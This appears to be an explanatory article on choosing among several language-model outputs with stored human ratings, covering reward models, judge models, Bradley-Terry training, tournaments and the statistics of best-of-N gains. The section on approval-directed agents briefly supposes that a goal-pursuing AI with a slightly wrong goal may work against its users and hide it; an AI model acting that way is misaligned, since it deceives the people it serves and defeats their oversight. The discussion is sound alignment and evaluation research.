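# Using stored human ratings to choose the best of several AI outputs

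## What does it mean to choose an answer using ratings of other answers?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write many different answers to the same request. People can read and rate all of them to decide which one the user sees, or a program can choose using ratings that people gave earlier to other answers. Developers like using a program because human rating is slow and expensive. But this method assumes that the earlier ratings are a good guide to the quality of new answers.

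In an invented example, a tenant asks a model for an email to the landlord about a broken boiler, and the model writes four. Email A is two curt lines. Email B names the fault and politely asks for a repair date. Email C apologises so much that the request is easy to miss. Email D is long and firm, and cites a legal deadline for repairs. Three people grade every email from 1 to 10. Separately, a program trained on thousands of earlier ratings scores each email.

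| Email | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean grade | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The people choose B and the program chooses D. Rater 2 gave D a 3 after looking up the legal deadline in it and finding it was wrong. Without that rater, B and D would tie. The program did not look anything up. It chose D because it had learned that people tend to like thorough, specific letters like D.

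### The terms

Each email is a *candidate*: one of several outputs that a system produced for the same request and from which it will return one. What the three people do is *direct rating*, because they judge the very candidates now on offer. *Stored ratings* are judgements that people made of earlier outputs and that someone kept for reuse. (If the tenant's service keeps the twelve grades above, they become stored ratings for the next request.)

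A *scorer* is anything that gives a candidate a number or a rank without a person reading it. For computer code, a set of automatic tests is a scorer, and it needs no ratings. But such checks work only where a machine can verify the output, and they miss things like tone and helpfulness, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how developers use human judgements of AI outputs.

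There are two main kinds of scorer for that sort of task. A *reward model* learns from stored ratings to predict how people would rate an output. Its builders usually start from a language model and replace the final layer, which picks the next word, with one that produces a single number. A *judge model* is a general language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judge models grade four candidates per request from 1 to 10 and chose the candidate with the highest grade. A judge model's grades vary between calls, and with one grade per candidate, about a fifth of the requests ended in a tie. Averaging eight grades per candidate cut the ties to 4.5%, at five times the cost.

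Stored ratings can be used to train a scorer or given to a judge model as examples, though a judge model can also work without them. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. They put between one and eight of a person's past judgements into the judge model's instructions and had the model predict that person's next one. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same procedure without examples.

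*Best-of-N* is a selection rule in which the system produces N candidates y₁ to y_N for a request x, computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each, and returns the candidate with the highest score. In the boiler case, N is 4 and the tenant gets D. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work from 44 occupations, also used an N of 4, with GPT-5 as the judge.

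### What a store of ratings contains

A record of a rating needs the request, the output or outputs, an identifier for the judge, and the judgement, either a grade or a choice between outputs. Liu and colleagues print an example from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants. The request was a question about whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the participant preferred the second answer.

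Stores of ratings differ in how much detail they keep. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses records with five parts: two items, the choice between them, a signal of how strong the preference was, such as the time taken to choose, and details such as the annotator's identity. The AI company Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" data, which is widely used by researchers, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not show who made each one.

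The form of the judgement varies too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes *Community Alignment*, a store built at Meta by asking each person to pick one answer out of four. Each pick yields three preferences, the winner over each loser, but doesn't rank the losers. The store holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and annotators also wrote down a reason for 44% of the comparisons. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both grades from 1 to 5 and choices between two answers, which annotators marked as strong or weak preferences. For the grades, 25 people judged each of 15 answers to each of 50 requests, which makes 18,750 labels. A scorer for boiler emails would probably need many more requests, with fewer labels for each.

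### What each way costs

The price of direct rating depends mostly on how hard the judging is. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), labeling whether a passage was relevant to a query, which is easier than judging an answer's quality, took a person 30 seconds and cost $0.10. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. The experts Patwardhan and colleagues hired took over an hour per comparison because they had to read reference files and inspect finished work.

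If each grade takes 30 seconds, the twelve grades for the boiler emails take six minutes of labour and cost $1.20. If the three raters work at the same time, the tenant waits two minutes, plus the time it takes to find them. If each grade takes seven minutes, choosing one email takes 84 minutes of labour.

Scorers are much cheaper, and their costs vary widely. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compared two scorers at finding mistakes in the steps of a task. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 tasks and typically took 7 to 10 seconds per task. A decision model, which returns probabilities and writes no text, cost $0.06 to $0.73 and took about 0.3 seconds. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar gap when scoring pairs of items and grading criteria. A decision model cost 1.3 cents per 1,000 pairs, while three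 general language models cost $0.37 to $4.11. Neither task is quite the same as choosing the best answer, but a reward model also returns a number and writes no text, so its running costs should be closer to the decision model's.

A judge model would be good enough for the tenant. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4's price as $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, where a token is a word or part of one. If the model reads 500 tokens and writes 150 to grade each email, grading all four costs 1.4 cents.

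Reusing ratings means first paying to build a store of them, a one-off cost that direct rating lacks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which describes a family of small reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a $50,000 budget, which buys 100,000 pairs of answers if a person checks each pair for $0.50. They suggest that a buyer could instead have people check half as many and spend the other $25,000 on cheap labels from language models, for a total of more than a million pairs.

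If a human judgement costs the same whether it is stored or used for a live decision, then how soon a store pays for itself depends only on the number of judgements. A store of 100,000 judgements breaks even after about 8,300 requests that would otherwise have needed twelve judgements each, leaving out the cost of training and running the scorer. A popular chatbot would reach that number very quickly, but a firm that needs forty difficult reports a year would never reach it with its own store, though it might use somebody else's.

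### What each way assumes

Direct rating depends on the assumptions that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one in the time they have and that their taste fairly represents the user's. Reusing stored ratings depends on both assumptions, since people made those ratings too, and adds two more.

One assumption is that the new candidates resemble the ones people rated. A reward model that is accurate on the kind of output it learned from can be unreliable on other kinds. If hardly any of the earlier letters cited the law, the ratings provided almost no evidence about whether a citation deserves trust, and the program in the boiler case scored D based on D's other features.

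Gaps like this can be systematic, because a store can only hold ratings of answers that somebody generated. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that supplies the candidates never writes the first kind, adding more raters won't show that anyone prefers it. Zhang and colleagues used a standard map of values from survey research to measure how often this happens. In 60 to 80% of cases, an ordinary set of four answers included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards "survival" values (economic and physical security). For *Community Alignment*, they therefore told a model to write answers that represent diverse values.

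The other added assumption is that people would still judge answers the same way. The PRISM participant's judgment about South Africa was sensible at the time, but it becomes wrong when the office changes hands. Tastes also change, more slowly and with less warning. One way to catch either problem is to have people also judge a small random sample of live decisions, then compare their choices with those made from the stored ratings.

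### Selecting is different from training

Developers also use scorers to train the model that writes the answers, and people often confuse this with using them to choose an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps that model from changing too much. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the generating model directly on the stored human choices.

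Best-of-N uses the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective", as Liu and colleagues put it in their survey, so it doesn't change the model that writes the answers. The model that wrote the four boiler emails will write tomorrow's emails in the same way, whichever one the scorer picked today. Developers can therefore add selection to almost any model, including one already trained on human preferences, and remove it later without altering the model. Selection takes extra computation on every request, since the system writes four emails to send one, whereas training takes a great deal of computation once and adds none per answer.

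Training and selection also place different demands on the stored ratings. Training changes what the model writes and can move it towards outputs that were rare or absent when people did the rating. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so the user receives an answer it wrote without influence from any score. This limits the damage a bad scorer can do but does not eliminate it, as email D shows. Choosing an answer using old ratings is selection in this sense, so evidence about training bears on it only indirectly.

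### Approval-directed agents

The same rule has been proposed as a way for an AI to make all of its decisions. In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), described an "approval-directed" agent. For each action it could take, the agent estimates the rating a human overseer would give if they thought about the action at length, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Best-of-N is the same procedure with candidates as the actions and a scorer providing the estimates.

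Christiano offered approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal. Somebody has to specify the goal, and a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the fact. Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to fail more gently, because if Hugh rated carelessly, the agent would act carelessly and people would notice. But Hugh's judgment limits how well the agent can act, since it takes an action only if the action looks good to him. In chess, it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if he is wrong. In its simple form, selection by human ratings has the same limit.

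In one version of the proposal, Hugh rates some actions and the agent learns from these examples to predict his ratings of the rest. This version uses a store of ratings and a reward model. Christiano was less comfortable with it, although he later came to think that real systems would look most like it. An example comes from his own programming, where he had written a rule to decide which of two methods a program should use for its next step. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his labels, and let the model choose, or ask him when it was unsure.

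In practice, raters spend less time on each judgement than the theory's "at length" suggests. Christiano imagined giving Hugh a few hours per question, and was wary of much longer because a person who thinks about something for years may end up with different priorities. The judgements in the cost figures above took half a minute, seven minutes and, for paid experts on professional work, a bit over an hour. Stores large enough to train a reward model mostly hold ratings from the quicker end of this range, because slower ones cost more, so even a scorer that predicted them perfectly would be predicting first impressions.

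Quick ratings also tend to leave out how much better one option is. Christiano's example is an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Suppose the rater, Hugh, knows whether the bridge will hold, and always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives, whereas a severe penalty for the collapse would have stopped it. A stored choice between two outputs has the same defect, because it records which output the rater preferred but not by how much. To address this, Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer how strong a preference is from response times, on the theory that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. They compare times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices, because some people are generally faster than others.

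Collectors can narrow the gap by asking raters to take more care. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asking annotators to also mark the passages they liked and disliked raised the time per pair from 419 to 455 seconds, an increase of only 9%, presumably because they had already read the responses closely. The protocol for *Skywork-Reward-V2* required annotators to use a search engine whenever a judgement depended on facts, and to have code run before they called it correct. Under the search rule, all three raters of the boiler emails would have looked up the deadline in D.

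## How are past ratings turned into a score for a new answer?

A stored rating applies to one answer, and the system will probably never write exactly that answer again. To score a new answer, a scorer has to learn from the stored ratings what the well-rated answers had in common. Reward models and judge models can both do this in different ways.

### Training on choices between two answers

The usual raw material for a reward model is a choice between two answers to the same request. The builder assumes that each answer has a hidden score s, and that only the gap between two scores affects how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

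P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the difference between two answers' scores to calculate each answer's chance of winning a comparison. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance.

During training, the model scores both answers in a stored pair, and the formula turns the scores into a probability for the choice the person made. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.05 when the probability is 95% and 3.0 when it is 5%.

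The boiler emails illustrate one step of training. People graded B highest, but the program scored it 1.4 and D 1.9. Suppose the program uses only two features and computes the score as 1 × politeness + 2 × detail. Email B has 0.8 for politeness and 0.3 for detail, while D has 0.1 and 0.9. Someone now adds the choice "B over D" to the store, and the program trains on it.

1. The gap s_B − s_D is −0.5, so the program gives the actual choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.38. The loss is 0.97.
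2. That probability is 0.62 short of certainty. Each weight changes by this shortfall, times the difference between B and D on the feature, times a step size, here 0.5. The weight on politeness rises by 0.62 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.22, and the weight on detail falls by 0.62 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.19.
3. With the new weights, 1.22 and 1.81, B scores 1.52 and D scores 1.75. The probability of the actual choice is now 0.44.

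A second step on the same pair would bring the two emails level, and a third would put B ahead.

The new weights apply to every other letter, so a polite note to a dentist now scores slightly higher, even though nobody has rated it. The program can also learn the wrong thing from a rating. Rater 2 marked D down because its legal deadline was false, but the program has no feature for false deadlines, so it lowered the weight on detail instead.

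A real reward model has many more features. Liu and colleagues report that a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) represents each answer with 4,096 values, and the 70-billion version uses 8,192. A final layer multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts both these weights and the network that produces the values, so the model can learn a feature such as "cites a law" on its own if that helps predict people's choices.

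The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any of the probabilities. A score from a Bradley-Terry model is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same request. The tenant can use these scores to choose between four emails, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough to send.

Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model, but it still produces a way to score answers. An answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these implicit scorers generally do worse than reward models built for the purpose.

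What a reward model learns also depends on which pairs people saw. Collectors often generate N answers, have someone choose the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs like these. Their cleanest result assumes that the person always identifies the best answer and that the losing answer is a fresh random one. The learned scores then put answers in the right order, but the gaps between scores depend on N. If no single answer is common, their formula simplifies to

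score = (N − 1) × log F + constant

where F is the fraction of all answers that this one beats. Compare an answer at the 90th percentile with one at the median. With N = 2, the model learns that the better one wins 64% of the time, and with N = 8, 98% of the time.

Larger sets of answers give a clearer signal per pair but leave fewer comparisons involving middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large set size, N, when human labels are scarce and a small one when producing answers is the main limit. In practice the losing answer comes from the same set as the winner, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit exactly, though it fits better as N grows.

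### Training on grades

If the stored ratings are grades, the model can predict the grade directly, using ordinary regression. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted grade and the grade people gave, so a prediction of 2.2 for an answer that people graded 3 has a loss of 0.64. The scores are on the same scale as the grades, so a service could hold back every letter with a predicted grade below 3.

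It was hard to tell whether training on grades or on choices works better, because public datasets held either grades or direct choices between answers, and the answers differed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) solved this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both for the same answers. Annotators saw a request with two answers and graded each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and said by how much (slightly better, better or much better). They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

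Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements and threw out pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. When two answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the choices contained information that the grades lacked.

The strength labels also record how much better one answer is, which a bare choice doesn't. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3. A "margin" loss subtracts m from the gap in the formula, so the winner has to lead by more when m is larger. A "scaled" loss multiplies the whole loss by m, so a judgement of "much better" would have made the first update in the boiler example three times as large.

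They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. The scores below are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five grades | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
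| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on choices differ by 0.3 points, too little to prefer either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the ratings matters less than using all the information in them. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone. The last row comes from increasing the second training round's changes to the model's weights by about half.

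The score of 94.1 was the highest among more than 140 reward models on the public RewardBench ranking in October 2024. But RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, and finding the best of sixteen good ones is harder. A team deciding what to collect would probably benefit from asking for both grades and comparisons, since an annotator who has read two answers closely enough to grade them needs little extra time to say which is better.

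### Fitting a judge model to stored grades

A judge model can already grade answers, so stored ratings are used to correct its grading. The simplest way is to write several sets of instructions for the judge and keep the one whose verdicts best match people's. Instructions can make a large difference. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts that asked the same model to judge whether a mathematical proof is correct, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 204 proofs. With one prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With another, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, and it still accepted 87% of all the correct proofs.

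A second method corrects the judge's grades without changing the judge itself. If a judge tends to give 8 where people give 6, a small program can learn the pattern from stored ratings and adjust new grades. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) describes a learned adjustment of this general kind. It more than doubled average agreement with people for judges that also had rated examples in their prompts. This approach suits commercial models that a customer can use but not retrain.

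If the judge model can be retrained, the stored ratings can be used to train it. The judge reads a request and an answer, reasons in writing, and gives a verdict. If the verdict matches the human one, reinforcement learning makes that line of reasoning more likely. Mahdavi and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 3,000 proofs graded by people. With their default prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. Training also removed most of the difference in performance between prompts, partly by making the strictest one slightly worse.

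The judge had not clearly become better at mathematics, though. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested it on solutions to problems with a known final answer. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspect that the judge had learned to recognise surface signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

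A scorer trained on stored ratings can reduce its loss by learning features that go along with high ratings but don't make an answer better, such as formatting. Researchers tested a simple rule on a set of human-graded proofs. The rule calls a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle. Otherwise, it calls the proof right if the text contains a row of three dashes and wrong if it doesn't. It agreed with the human grades 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked this well because the language models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the models that were best at proofs happened to separate sections with dashes.

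Training a judge model to explain its verdicts does not always improve its score. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their model to write out the annotators' reasons before its verdict, and another to give only the verdict. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second scored 90.0, both below the reward models in the table. A written explanation is still useful when a person makes the final decision.

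### Putting rated examples in the prompt

The system can also look up stored ratings when a new request arrives. A search program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored requests with the closest lists, and copies them into the judge's prompt along with their answers and ratings. For the boiler emails, it might find ratings of letters about a broken lift or a damp wall. The judge then uses these examples to grade the new candidates. It can use new ratings immediately, without retraining, but each judgement takes more computation because the prompt is longer.

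Showing a judge rated examples does not always improve its judgements. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, adding examples of each possible grade barely changed how well most judges agreed with people. One exception was the fluency of summaries, where agreement for Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. The longer prompts may have made the instructions harder for the models to follow. The examples were chosen to illustrate the grades, not for their similarity to the new item, so the result is only weak evidence about whether retrieving similar examples helps. The gain of up to 9.9 points in *PERSONAJUDGE* suggests that examples help more when they come from the person whose judgement the model must predict.

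### From scores to a choice

With a reward model, each candidate is scored only once, because scoring the same text again would return the same number, and the highest-scoring candidate is chosen. With a judge model, averaging repeated grades helps. Mahdavi and colleagues found that selection improved up to about 32 judgements per proof and then levelled off.

A judge that compares two candidates at a time needs a way to pick an overall winner, and the options come from sports tournaments. A knockout eliminates the loser of each comparison, so sixteen candidates require eight comparisons, then four, two and one, for a total of 15. Double elimination removes a candidate after its second loss. At the other extreme, a round robin compares every pair and chooses the candidate with the most wins.

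A Swiss tournament lies in between. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses one to rank mathematical texts by their relevance to a query. It pairs candidates at random in the first round. In each later round, a candidate meets a new opponent whose number of wins is as close as possible to its own. Most comparisons are then between candidates of similar quality, where the outcome is hardest to predict and so most informative.

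| Procedure | Work for 16 candidates |
|---|---|
| Highest single score | 16 scores, no comparisons |
| Average of repeated grades | 128 grades at 8 each, 512 at 32 each |
| Knockout | 15 comparisons |
| Double elimination | 30 or 31 comparisons |
| Swiss, four rounds | 32 comparisons |
| Every pair | 120 comparisons |

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Swiss" for a procedure that compares every pair, so the name does not always indicate how many comparisons a method needs.

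After a Swiss tournament, the Bradley-Terry formula can turn the results into scores. A program searches for the candidate scores that make the judge's comparisons most probable, and it starts from scratch for each request. When the formula is used to train a reward model, old ratings instead determine the weights of a network that computes a score from an answer's text.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) fits scores in this way after comparing each candidate with four random others, which for 16 candidates also comes to 32 comparisons. Unlike win counts, the fitted scores account for the strength of the opposition, so a candidate that won three of its four matches against good opponents scores higher than one that did so against poor ones. The method also slightly penalizes large scores, because otherwise an unbeaten candidate's best-fitting score would be infinite.

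Four Swiss rounds among 16 candidates take 32 comparisons and leave exactly one candidate unbeaten. The 15 comparisons between unbeaten candidates form a knockout tournament. The other 17 mostly rank the remaining candidates, so they add little if the aim is only to find a winner. A candidate can recover from an unlucky early loss only if the tournament has more rounds, each of which adds eight comparisons.

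Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, compared the procedures directly. For each problem, a model wrote eight candidates. Five prompted judges, each assessing one aspect such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, voted on each match. One task was to complete the last move of a chess game with a legal square. GPT-5.2 was right 57.3% of the time with a single attempt, and at least one of its eight attempts was right for 80% of the problems. Choosing among the eight with a knockout raised accuracy to 70.0%, with a Swiss tournament to 70.3%, and with double elimination to 72.3%.

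Comparing every pair reached 75.7%. Guan and Du still recommend the knockout, which needs 7 comparisons for eight candidates instead of 28. But by these figures, the knockout achieved only a little over half of the possible gain, while comparing every pair achieved about four-fifths. On a second task, finding a strong chess move, the knockout did slightly better than the Swiss tournament and double elimination with GPT-5.2 and slightly worse with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an important decision, the extra 21 comparisons could easily be worthwhile.

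The number of calls is often higher than the number of comparisons because of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of whether it is shown first or second. When GPT-5-mini judged candidates from GPT-5.2, it chose the one shown first only 32 to 36% of the time. Guan and Du therefore ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and chose at random if the two verdicts disagreed. With two orders and five judges, a knockout among 16 candidates takes 150 calls.

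It is less clear whether comparing answers works better than grading each one separately. A knockout tournament can work with a trained judge. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose with each round. But when Mahdavi and colleagues compared an all-pairs tournament with the average of 32 grades, the better method depended on the model and the set of proofs. One of their two sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by 3.4 points. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a strong grader that scored each proof alone beat both kinds of tournament. The quality of the judge probably matters more than the procedure.

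Knockouts and grading also work well together when there are too many candidates to grade each one thoroughly. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs for a problem, ran a knockout until 16 were left, and graded each of those 32 times. This took 752 model calls, instead of the 8,192 needed to grade all 256 proofs 32 times. On one hard problem from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad, this procedure chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler baseline never did.

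### What do stored ratings add if a model can judge unaided?

A general model can grade the boiler emails without seeing any stored ratings, and on some tasks such models already match human graders. On the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 agreed with human graders 90.8% of the time without training on their grades. Training on those grades raised the agreement of a model with 8 billion parameters from 71.3% to 88.1%, so in that case the stored grades mainly provided a judge that was cheaper to run.

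Taste is a better test of what ratings add, because a model can't work out by reasoning alone what a particular group of people will enjoy. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studied taste using short stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The stored ratings were readers' upvotes, and in each pair of stories written for the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counted as preferred.

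Votes also reflect things other than quality, and Fein and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. They kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. The longer story still had more votes in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story had more. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

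The best trained models chose the more popular story 78% of the time. One was a Bradley-Terry reward model built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and another was a small judge model trained to answer "A" or "B". The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and an untrained Llama model the same size as the reward model scored 58%. Training the judge to explain its choice before answering reduced its accuracy to 72%.

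Selecting the ratings carefully mattered more than having many of them. Fein and colleagues also built stores of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs with weaker filters, and a small reward model trained on them levelled off at 65 to 70% on the same test. Without the correction for length, the model mostly learned to choose the longer story.

The test on new stories was less encouraging. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 compared the top story with the bottom one. They preferred the top story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues present this as validation, and the model did better than chance. But the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, so a user who got the top story instead of a random one would probably notice little difference.

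One likely reason is that the model had learned from stories written by people and was now ranking stories written by machines. It also did badly on five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of machine-written or edited text. Its accuracy was 47% to 54% on four of them, where guessing would give 50%, and 67% on the fifth. The model had learned a good deal from stored ratings about what one community liked in one kind of story, but not much about writing in general.

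The untrained judges in *LitBench* date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. General models have improved a great deal since, so the five-point lead that trained judges had may no longer exist. Guan and Du offer a newer comparison, though on problems that mostly have a right answer. They compared a reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family, choosing among eight candidates, with untrained judges running a knockout tournament. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly when GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates and GPT-5-mini was the judge.

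| Task | Most common answer | Reward model | Judge asked which is better | Judge asked about five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT (harder competition mathematics) | 26.9 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.0 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Legal chess moves | 52.7 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

The judge that was asked five separate questions beat the reward model on every task, and did so again with candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B. But a judge that was only asked which solution was better, five times per match, did about as well as the reward model. With Gemini's candidates, the reward model equalled or beat this simpler judge on all five tasks. The untrained judge's advantage therefore came from the questions somebody had written for it. It also needed much more computation, since a knockout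 among eight candidates took 70 calls in which the judge reasoned in writing, while the reward model needed only eight quick scores.

Written questions can express some preferences too. Without collecting ratings from people who like short answers, Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave its vote triple weight. The chosen AIME solutions became 13 to 16% shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. A tenants' service could likewise add a question about whether any legal claim in a letter is correct, which would address the problem with email D more directly than thousands of ratings.

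This only works for preferences that somebody can put into words. Fein and colleagues tried several sets of instructions for their untrained judges, some of which described what Reddit readers tend to reward, such as original ideas, emotional impact and clever twists. Even with the instructions that worked best for each model family, the judges did worse than a small model trained on the votes.

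## How much is gained by producing more candidates and choosing one?

Choosing one of the four boiler emails at random would give an expected mean grade of 6.5. Choosing the best one would give 8.3, so selection could add at most 1.8 points. The program chose D, which added 0.2. Its *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a scorer achieves, was 9%.

*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a paper on choosing a robot's next action, splits the gain from any scorer in the same way. The gain over a random pick equals how much better the best candidate is than a random one, minus how much worse the scorer's pick is than the best. A larger N increases the possible improvement, but it also increases how much the scorer can lose by missing the best candidate. Which effect is larger depends on how closely scores follow quality.

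### The gain from the top score

Suppose that, among the candidates for one request, quality and score are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve, and they rise together along a straight line, with scatter). Their correlation is r, which is 1 for a scorer that ranks perfectly and 0 for one that knows nothing. If both are measured in standard deviations from their average, then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × error

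where the error has an average of zero and is unrelated to the score. The gain follows in three steps.

1. The system returns the candidate with the highest score. On average that score is e_N, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. The choice depended only on the scores, so the winner's error still averages zero.
3. The winner's expected quality is therefore r × e_N. Multiplying by σ, the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, turns this into grade points:

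expected gain = r × σ × e_N

A perfect scorer would gain σ × e_N, so under these assumptions recovery is exactly r for any N. A scorer with r = 0.5 gets half of the available gain whether it chooses from four candidates or four hundred.

The table assumes r = 0.5 and a σ of 1.3 points, roughly the spread of the boiler emails' mean grades.

| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum (e_N) | Expected gain in points |
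|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.15 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.52 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.84 |

The first three extra emails add 0.67 points, while the last 192 add 0.31. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows why returns diminish so quickly. When a scorer's errors are normally distributed, the expected top score grows only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Raising it by one standard deviation from its value at 64 candidates would take about 1,400 candidates in total.

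Improving the scorer can help more than increasing N. With 16 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.66 improves the result as much as producing another 48 candidates.

Real scorers follow the formula fairly closely. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had five judge models each choose among four answers to about 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores for the same request, and its recovery was 69%. Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and a recovery of 19%. Recovery was also within about six percentage points of the prediction for the other three judges. In a larger run, with GPT-5 judging 5,000 requests, the correlation was 0.27 and recovery was 21%. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, which the formula leaves out.

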